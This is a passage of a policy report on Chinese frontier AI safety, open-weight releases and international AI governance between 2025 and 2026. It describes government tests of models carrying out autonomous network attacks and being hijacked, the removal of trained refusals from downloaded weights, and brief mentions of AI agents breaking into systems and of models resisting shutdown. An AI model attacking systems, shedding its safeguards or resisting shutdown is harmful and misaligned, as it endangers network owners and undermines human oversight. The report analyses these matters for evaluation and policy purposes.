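Z.ai had published coding results for the model but none for cyber ability, hijacking or safeguards. The results suggest that Z.ai had worked on safeguards but left large gaps in them, and that it told the public little about the safeguards or the gaps.

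CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, has a stake in how Chinese models are rated. When it evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, its parent agency, NIST, quoted the commerce secretary as saying the report showed that "American AI dominates". In 2026 CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading American models and weaker than DeepSeek's own figures suggested, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. But CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 includes results that reflect well on Z.ai, such as the one on hijacking, and CAISI reproduced the company's own scores on two tests before relying on its set-up.

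The test set-up affects the comparison more than any obvious bias does. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but it tested the safeguards of American models with their developers' additional filters switched on. The test fairly shows what someone could do with a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2, but it may understate the protection on Z.ai's own service, which CAISI did not test.

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack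 in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent it from trying.

The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. The test network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-protected company would be a harder target. A British institute took part, which makes it less likely that American commercial interests decided the result, but both institutes work for governments that regard China as a rival.

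That suspicion applies less to the Chinese tests. Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform that gives each model a risk index based on its capabilities and how safely it behaves. In its first report, *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, the highest index rose over a year by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control. The indices of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low. Those of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and later fell in some areas.

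Concordia AI has published two more rounds in 2026. In May it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform in July, so the August figures may not be directly comparable with earlier ones.

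Concordia AI helped to write the Shanghai framework and has an interest in showing that such work is needed. But it is also a Beijing organisation that depends on good relations with Chinese institutions, so its ranking of American models as safer is more credible. The May results don't fully support either view of Chinese developers. Companies seem to be getting better at stopping harmful users, whom regulators and customers already worry about, but not at preventing harmful behaviour by the models themselves. This trend appeared across the frontier models that Concordia AI monitors and was not specific to Chinese ones.

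In July 2025 CAICT, a state-linked body, tested the code-writing of 15 models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. One measure was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code. But as ChinAI pointed out, CAICT anonymised most of the results, so the public could not tell which company needed to fix the high-risk models.

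### Why open-weight release is the hardest case

Nobody can recall published weights, and the developer cannot screen requests or check accounts when people run downloaded copies. Users can also remove the model's trained refusals through further training or by suppressing the internal signals that produce them. CAISI therefore described its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it. In *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, Xu (2026) reported that Stephen Casper, a contributor to the International AI Safety Report, thinks open models suffer more from weak risk management and governance than from unsolved technical problems.

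On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. The decision is the best evidence that a Chinese company has taken this problem seriously. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for such a delay. Z.ai gave the model to selected partners first and planned to offer its most sensitive cyber functions only to verified users.

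Z.ai had reason for caution. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks, open-weight models improved quickly over the summer:

| Model | ExploitBench score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open, June 2026) | 21% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 (open, July 2026) | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 (open, August 2026) | 54% | Z.ai |
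| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 41% | CAISI |
| Mythos Preview (closed) | 57% | CAISI |
| Mythos 5 (closed, restricted) | 78% | Z.ai |

The testers used different set-ups, so small differences in scores mean little. In their joint test, for example, UK AISI and CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent. But GLM-5.3's score was close to that of Mythos Preview, one of two closed models whose abilities had prompted international warnings in April.

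Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days before its own deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Its partners had eleven days to find and fix flaws before everyone else could use the model. Once the weights were public, identity checks and screening protected only Z.ai's own service. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic have placed lasting limits on access to their strongest cyber models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

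Sceptics can also regard the delay as good marketing, since it implied to customers that GLM-5.3 was almost too powerful to release, and Z.ai's announcement echoed the language of Anthropic's restricted programme for Mythos. Still, Z.ai publicly accepted that a model's abilities could justify withholding its weights, which is the principle behind frontier safety policies.

#### The Chinese case for openness

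Z.ai argues that a few closed-model companies should not decide who gets advanced tools for cyber defence, because small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software need them too. It offered to audit selected projects and give their defenders access. An example that supported its case came in July 2026, when Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to defend itself against the OpenAI agents that had broken into its systems.

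Openness also helps countries that cannot afford to train their own models. Singapore's national AI programme has built a model on Alibaba's Qwen, and developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Participants in Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026) discussed how far open models could count as global public goods. Xue Lan and his colleagues had used the same term for AI safety.

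Open release also has less generous motives. Training a leading open-weight model costs about $200 million, and a company that lets everyone download it gives up much of the income that could repay the cost. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, proposed five explanations, several of which may be true at once. Graham Webster, writing for Tech Policy Press, pointed to the prestige of sharing leading technology while American companies keep even their older models closed. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called open release a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and said that China had begun to profit from it. The committee wants to build up an American alternative, which gives it a reason to stress the strategic motive. But that motive matters for safety, because a government that values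 foreign users' dependence on its models will be slower to restrict them.

#### The reply

Attackers can download the same tools as defenders, and they need to find only one unrepaired flaw. Hospitals and small companies are often slow to repair their software. Hugging Face's experience shows that defenders benefit from a capable model, but not that everyone needs the weights, since a developer could give vetted defenders access through its own service. Z.ai would answer that the developer then chooses who counts as a defender.

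Defenders also have less time than before. UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten. When a closed model gains a dangerous ability, defenders can expect an open-weight model with similar ability and no reliable safeguards within about half a year. The shorter gap also weakens the American approach of restricting access to particular models. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) connected this problem directly to Chinese releases.

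Three days after the GLM-5.3 announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that such models would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". His company sells closed models, so the warning also serves its business. The results for Kimi K3 suggest that the alarm was premature for at least some open models. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of its target in any of 41 attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 on average. But those results apply only to the models available that month. GLM-5.3 followed four weeks later, and the weakness of open models supports the case for openness only until they improve.

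Tech Policy Press concluded from the open distribution of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that Beijing did not consider them an unacceptable risk. The day after Kimi K3 came out, Xi both encouraged open source and warned about AI's speed. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) linked this tension to the lack of reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities.

State support for open models has been substantial, but Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, saw no guarantee that it would continue. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that by July 2026 some analysts expected the policy to change soon. In Concordia AI's reading, the export controls proposed in October would not end open release.

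### Adding safety policies to China's emergency system

Zhang and colleagues, who work at Chinese, British and American universities, think China could require frontier safety policies without inventing a new system. Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. In September 2025 TC260 applied these phases to generative AI in guidelines that set out ten types of incident and four levels of severity. Most of the types are familiar security problems, such as tampering with a model.

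Safety policies would strengthen the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues compare these policies to building codes that prevent fires, as opposed to fire escapes. Regular tests would warn officials before AI causes damage.

Their proposal would add two requirements to the CAC's filing procedure for public AI services. A developer would have to submit a safety policy that sets several thresholds beyond its current model's abilities and lists the measures it would take at each. It would also have to test for catastrophic risk as well as forbidden content, perhaps with the Shanghai laboratory's tests. The CAC could refuse the filing of a developer that had not done both.

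Suppose a company's current model can find flaws in software but cannot attack a whole network unaided. The company would name unaided network attacks as a threshold and promise in writing what it would do if a later model crossed it, for instance limit access to verified users and keep the weights private. If a test showed the next model completing such an attack, the company would already know what to do, and the regulator could judge it against its promise. In an emergency, the company could suspend access, while cloud providers looked for unauthorised copies and cut off their computing power.

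The proposal has some precedent in the early TC260 draft on long-term risks, which also mentioned self-replication and malware before the committee dropped the passage. Regulators also moved quickly to restrict the open-source agent OpenClaw in state-owned firms and government agencies after it spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026. The national network emergency centre warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important data. But regulators acted mainly over data security and only after the agent was in wide use, and a model capable of catastrophic harm might leave them less time to respond.

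Zhang and colleagues admit that tests cannot detect a danger nobody has thought of, and that the scheme depends on honest reporting and sensible thresholds. A company that sets its own thresholds could set them so high that no model would reach them, while thresholds set by officials could soon be out of date. The filing procedure exempts models that a company uses only internally, and the proposal would too. Legislators could close this gap by putting the duty into a future AI law, the alternative Zhang and colleagues suggest.

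### How to tell the two readings apart

The strongest evidence that concern changes what developers do would be a Chinese developer publishing a threshold, finding that its own model has crossed it, and then keeping the weights private while a competitor releases a similar model. The developer would have to publish the threshold first, because otherwise it could write one to fit a decision it had already made. It would also have to hold the weights back for more than eleven days. Another pledge or framework would not settle the dispute, because a company that wanted only a good reputation would publish one too.

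Even then, outsiders would need to know why a company kept its weights private. It might do so to earn more from its own service, or because export rules required it. These explanations would become less likely if the company published the test result and let an independent tester confirm it.

The strongest confirmation of the sceptics' view would be a developer releasing a model's weights on schedule after the model crossed the developer's own published threshold. Moonshot came close in July 2026, although it had no published threshold. UK AISI and CAISI first published their findings on Kimi K3 four days before the company's deadline for releasing the weights, and the release went ahead. In October, Concordia AI reported that Kimi had begun to curb offensive cyber use. This may protect the company's own service, but it cannot change the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

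Even if a developer showed restraint, official concern might not be the cause. Z.ai, for example, may have been copying Anthropic or reassuring foreign customers. The state's influence would be clearer if the CAC approved a model's answers about politics but still refused or delayed the model because of what it could do, such as help with a weapon or resist shutdown.

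## Which international body should govern AI

Chinese officials want governments to make rules for AI under the United Nations, where every state has an equal vote in the General Assembly and developing countries are the majority. The United States and its allies have preferred small groups that share tests and standards, and since 2025 the US government has rejected central control altogether. The dispute is over whether the few states that can test frontier models for dangerous abilities should also write the rules.

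### China's case, from the 2023 initiative to the 2025 plan

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a forum in Beijing on China's overseas infrastructure programme. He proposed that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. He opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' technology, and supported UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI. The initiative also included a proposal for testing and assessment based on levels of risk.

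The case rests on two arguments. The first is that governments are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. The second is that a country without computing power or trained engineers can neither benefit much from AI nor check whether a foreign system is safe. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from the UN's scientific panel on AI that supports the second argument. The panel estimated that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for all other countries. By these figures, China is much closer to the United States than to most of the countries it speaks for.

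In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity-building, which means help with training, infrastructure and access to technology. More than 140 countries sponsored it, and the United States supported it. China had co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that March. Neither resolution is binding. They show that the two governments could agree at the UN on texts that required nothing specific of either. The Chinese resolution also called for a non-discriminatory business environment, which Chinese diplomats can cite against American chip controls.

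The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 turned these principles into 13 areas of work, including computing infrastructure, open-source technology, data, energy use, technical standards and safety. The plan supports the UN as the main channel and endorses a scientific panel and a dialogue between governments, both of which the General Assembly was then negotiating. On the day the plan was released, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new organisation outside the UN system.

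### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Xi took up the proposal in November 2025 at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the organisation as an independent intergovernmental body, headquartered in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is therefore not a UN agency, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

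TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the first signatories, along with ten African and 12 Asian countries. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists six former Soviet republics among the 29. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed at the end of July, the Beijing news site Qianlong reported. By 9 November China's Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Xinhua. That is about a fifth of the UN's membership, and no G7 country is among the known signatories.

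The treaty takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, according to the decision published in Beijing Daily. Russia's government accepted it later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, the Russian state agency Sputnik reported on 19 November. The organisation would legally exist after one more ratification, unless a smaller signatory has already ratified the treaty without publicity. In November the Foreign Ministry still spoke of getting the organisation into operation.

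Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through the treaty article by article. It creates two organs:

- **The Council** includes all member states and takes the decisions. It seeks consensus first. If that fails, a proposal needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and two-thirds of all members must attend.
- **The Secretariat** is the organisation's only other organ. The Council may also create subsidiary bodies.

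If all 38 founders joined, 26 would have to attend, and if all 26 voted, 18 votes would pass a decision. China would have one vote, like every other member. Its influence would come more from designing and hosting the organisation and having the most technology to offer.

Members pay according to a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, with a separate class for the least developed countries. The organisation may also accept money from companies, individuals and other bodies if the Council agrees and the money does not distort its purposes. Any state may apply to join, and a member may leave with a year's notice.

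One of the organisation's four purposes is to address AI risks jointly and promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI, but none of its listed functions involves testing models, inspecting developers or investigating accidents. Those functions are to match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, build skills, coordinate rules and standards, encourage open-source development, support the UN's work and cooperate with other organisations. The treaty covers only civilian AI.

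Magliveras thinks the organisation could still produce binding principles without another treaty. But Chinese officials have indicated that membership will not place "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others, according to Yicai, a Shanghai financial news service, which also reported that capacity-building would come first. This makes joining easier for governments that want training and computing power, but it also makes the organisation unlikely to adopt a rule that would delay a dangerous model.

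### The Western alternatives

The alternative closest to actual safety work is the network of AI safety institutes. Governments agreed to form it at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

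The members' first joint exercise was a modest test of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1, covering academic knowledge, invented facts and use of several languages. Its main purpose was to find out whether different institutes could run the same test and compare results. By July 2025 the members were testing whether AI agents leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks. Governments that trust each other can do such work more easily, because a good test of weapons knowledge contains sensitive questions and a report on how a safeguard fails is useful to an attacker. These are serious reasons to keep membership small, but they apply less to methods that anyone could safely publish.

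The summit series that began at Bletchley Park was meant to include more countries. It did, but safety took up less of each meeting:

- **Seoul, May 2024.** Companies made their voluntary safety commitments. China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement.
- **Paris, February 2025.** China and about 60 other parties endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.
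- **New Delhi, February 2026.** The United States and China both endorsed the final declaration, which was voluntary and general.

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, took a narrower approach. Its Hiroshima process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, and the OECD later added a framework through which companies report how they follow it. Most of the leading Western developers answer to G7 governments, so a few leaders can agree on common expectations without waiting for all 193 UN member states. However, a code for those developers does not cover models made in China.

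In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, had accused such bodies of promoting burdensome regulation and of letting Chinese companies shape standards for surveillance. At the UN in July 2026 American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to TNW. The underlying issue is power, because the United States has three-quarters of the large-scale computing capacity and so has more to lose than any other country from a body in which it has one vote.

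The United States has instead built coalitions around supply and trade. It launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure chips, AI and rare earths, and the group had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. At the group's second summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI-led growth. Like China's organisation, these coalitions deal mostly with access to technology.

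| Forum | Who takes part | Work on dangerous models by late 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | 40 experts; all 193 member states | First report on the evidence | No tests, rules or policy recommendations |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members | A stated purpose, with no testing function | Still being set up |
| Network of institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its founding | Joint tests | China is outside; no authority over developers |
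| AI summits | Dozens of states, including China and the United States | Company pledges | Voluntary, with a new agenda each time |
| G7 | Seven democracies and the EU | Code of conduct and company reports | Voluntary; covers no Chinese developer |
| Manchester Compact | The G20, if it agrees | Proposed standards and independent checks | Not yet negotiated |

### Speed and legitimacy in Geneva and Shanghai

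Supporters of small groups usually argue that such groups can act quickly, while supporters of universal bodies argue that everyone has reason to accept those bodies' decisions. The meetings of July 2026 gave some evidence on both points.

The UN process has been slow. Governments committed to a panel and a dialogue in September 2024, and the General Assembly set the terms in resolution 79/325 in August 2025. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, 22 months after the initial commitment. The panel estimated that the length of software tasks AI agents can manage doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would have doubled three to five times in those 22 months. A second session will follow in New York in May 2027, and the dialogue has no mandate to meet after that.

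The General Assembly appointed the scientific panel's 40 members in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio, published its first report less than five months later. The report found that reliable methods of controlling AI agents were lagging behind the agents' abilities. The chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the evidence. This protects the panel's standing with governments that disagree, but it leaves the decisions to the dialogue between governments, which made none.

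The Geneva dialogue had a stronger claim to legitimacy than any other AI meeting because all 193 UN member states could attend, along with companies, researchers and civil society. Experts discussed it privately two weeks later. According to a summary by Tanner and colleagues, more than one participant called it the first genuine opportunity for developing countries to influence global AI governance, while others found it abstract. The United States, which has the most advanced models, took part but did not give the meeting much weight. It sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

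The consultations before Geneva drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This supports Beijing's claim that its agenda addresses what many governments want. It also suggests that giving each country one vote would not by itself produce strict rules on frontier AI, because safety is not governments' first priority.

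Small groups did not always do better. The G7 leaders met at Évian in June 2026 and had lunch with the heads of several leading AI companies. They adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online, and discussed sharing information about incidents. Their texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, although ministers had overseen an update to its reporting framework a month before. Seven governments can move quickly only if they want the same thing, and it was no longer clear that the G7 members did on frontier safety.

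The case for small groups is stronger for testing. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 and published their findings before Moonshot released the weights, which no UN body could have done. But the institutes had no authority over Moonshot, and their network had no Chinese member to take the results to regulators in Beijing, who could have acted on them.

#### Whether a universal body shelters its members

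Critics of universal bodies also fear that states will use them to avoid scrutiny. A government could cite its membership as proof of responsibility while a consensus rule prevented anyone from examining its companies. The treaty signed in Shanghai gives grounds for this fear, since it has no inspection function and officials have promised few constraints. In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, speakers called the organisation "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments.

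So far, however, the organisation has not reduced scrutiny. No foreign body had a right to inspect Chinese laboratories in 2025, and outsiders can still test the open-weight models that those laboratories publish. The organisation would shield developers from scrutiny if a member cited it as a reason to refuse an inspection or a request for information about an accident. That can't have happened yet, because the organisation has barely begun to exist. The American position gives developers similar protection, because a government that rejects international control also keeps foreign inspectors away from its own companies.

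A Chinese proposal made in Geneva came closer to the work that safety needs than the one made in Shanghai. At a UN technology summit in Geneva in the week of the dialogue, CAICT launched an initiative asking organisations around the world to pool their tests and evaluation skills for large models. The initiative is voluntary, and CAICT would gain standing from leading it. But British, American and Chinese institutes could all use shared tests without belonging to the same organisation, and poorer countries could use them to check the models they import.

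### Influence, markets and the countries left out

The main criticism of China's plan is that it wins customers and votes in developing countries in the name of governance. The treaty makes this easy to argue, because a platform that matches AI demand with supply will often lead buyers to Chinese companies, and common standards tend to favour the companies that helped write them. Officials also want members to pursue their own versions of China's "AI Plus" programme. At the Shanghai conference, the state planning agency published a collection of successful AI projects from more than 20 countries, which is ordinary export promotion.

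Influence at the UN may matter more than sales. Dozens of governments that receive training and equipment through the Shanghai organisation could vote with China on what counts as responsible AI, including how far a state may use it to monitor its citizens. This is a forecast, since the organisation has not yet proposed any rules.

The state-run Economic Daily argued in *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026) that developing countries are seriously under-represented in the existing system, and that governance is fragmented while the technology advances quickly. It presented China's ratification in under four months as proof of urgency. Guterres similarly told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and called the new organisation a natural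 development of Xi's 2023 initiative.

The complaint is largely accurate. Kenya was the only African founder of the institutes' network. The G7 invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea to discussions at Évian, but only as guests. When Washington blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, it reminded even governments close to the United States that they depend on its decisions. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance about access to American models. An Asian diplomat told Reuters, as quoted by TNW, that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries". The word "portrays" suggests that governments can see the self-interest in China's offer and still find it worth accepting.

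They have not had to choose a side, either. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the Shanghai treaty three weeks later, and its president praised China's leadership at the conference. For a middle-sized country, belonging to both is a sensible way to get chips from one and training from the other. Some experts in the July discussion worried that the two groupings would divide the world into blocs. Kazakhstan's example suggests that this depends on whether Washington or Beijing starts to require countries to join only one.

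The same experts described the Shanghai organisation as having few African members, which conflicts with TNW's count of ten among the first 29. Their stronger point was that Chinese capacity-building has come more through free model releases than through diplomatic commitments. A ministry in Tanzania can already download a Chinese model, but it lacks people who can test and maintain the model. The new organisation has not said how much it will spend on training them.

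The reply is therefore stronger as an argument about access than about safety. Membership may bring a country computing power and influence over standards, but it gives the country no say over whether a laboratory in Hangzhou or San Francisco releases a model that could attack its hospitals. No Western forum gives it that say either.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to use the G20, which is between the two in size and whose presidency it takes over in 2027. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, presented Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement on AI. The G20 includes the United States, China and the European Union, as well as Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, which all signed the Shanghai treaty. It is small enough to negotiate in one room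 and contains nearly all the countries that train frontier models.

Burnham described the content on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
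- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The British AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. This partly addresses the Chinese complaint, because a government without its own testers could use British ones, though it would still depend on British judgement about what to test.

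In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China. The United States may hesitate because it has refused central control, though a compact without a new regulator might not count as central control. China may doubt that Britain is neutral, since Britain's institute tests Chinese models jointly with its American counterpart. But Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit despite strong opposition, and Xi's own call for AI to remain under human control is almost the same as Burnham's first guardrail.

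The third guardrail, an independent check, will be the hardest to negotiate. Chinese and American leaders can both promise human control without changing anything, but an independent check requires companies to show their models and records to outsiders. If each government appoints its own experts, other governments may not believe their findings. Foreign experts may learn how to copy a model while checking whether it is safe.

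## Whether Beijing and Washington can cooperate without trust

China and the United States have agreed to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, hold talks on AI and warn each other about AI incidents. None of these promises lets either government inspect what the other is doing. The two governments can cooperate without trust where each gains by keeping its word or can check whether the other has kept its. Warnings about accidents and exchanges on testing can meet that condition, but limits on unreleased models would meet it only if inspectors were allowed into laboratories and data centres.

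### The government talks, from Geneva to Washington

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk. The Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side, with support from the science ministry, the NDRC, the CAC and MIIT. Beijing seemed to value the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had valued earlier talks on climate.

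Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Concordia AI's newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva round with producing this statement. The statement covers only that decision, so either country may still use AI to watch for incoming missiles or advise commanders. A president with ten minutes to decide could rely heavily on a machine's warning and still satisfy the statement.

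The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risk for two years. Donald Trump reopened the subject with Xi during a state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's Foreign Ministry had confirmed on 19 May that the governments would hold a dialogue. The ministry gave no agenda. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had called more broadly for a "race to the top" on safety. American media listed autonomous weapons, misuse of open-source tools and unexpected behaviour by AI systems among the summit's topics, but The Wire China noted that officials had not confirmed this. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left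 unresolved*, specialists saw the new channels as promising but uncertain.

Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described them as the first on AI under the Trump administration. By then trade negotiators had taken over the subject. China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At those talks, held just before Xi's state visit to Washington, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

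Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. As the summit closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had ended without a formal AI agreement, but the White House announced one late that night.

### Two texts of the same agreement

Each government published its own account of the September agreement. The American account appeared in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese account was part of a list that Caixin counted as eight points of consensus. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

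| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", a term researchers use for systems far beyond human ability. The White House said he and Xi had agreed to adopt the term, but the Chinese government did not use it in its own text. In November, China's state news agency still wrote "AI" when reporting Xi's words and "super intelligence" when reporting Trump's. The difference does little harm as long as everyone knows that both terms mean the same thing, but it would matter in a binding agreement, because a lawyer could argue that a promise about superintelligence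 does not apply to the models of 2026.

The omissions in both texts are more serious. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

The governments also disagree about whether the dialogue should lead to global rules for AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Asked on 28 September whether the dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide, China's Foreign Ministry spokesman said that the UN should be the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to Washington (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental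 dialogue*, 2026). A month later Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua (2026).

China and the United States can maintain a hotline for AI incidents despite this disagreement, because neither government has to accept the other's view of the UN to use it. The disagreement would prevent them from adopting common standards, since they would first have to settle whether other countries should follow them.

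### What came of the exchange due in November

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Bessent said that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen the following week. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up the direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

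The leaders met for about an hour on 19 November and also had trade, Iran and Taiwan to discuss. According to China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump named super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for closer cooperation. The account does not mention the dialogue, the incident channel or any exchange on testing, so it is unclear whether the governments regarded this conversation as the promised exchange or left the exchange to their officials.

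Bessent reported a more definite result. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives two versions of it from the same interview. In one, people should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A ship's gun that shoots down missiles on its own would break the first rule but comply with the second. China's account of the meeting has no military pledge, and Udinmwen (2026) found in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how such a pledge would work.

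The 2024 nuclear statement is better documented than the military pledge because both governments published it. Beijing has not confirmed the pledge in its own words, so for now the pledge is best read as an American account of a private conversation. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Private talks and the nuclear statement

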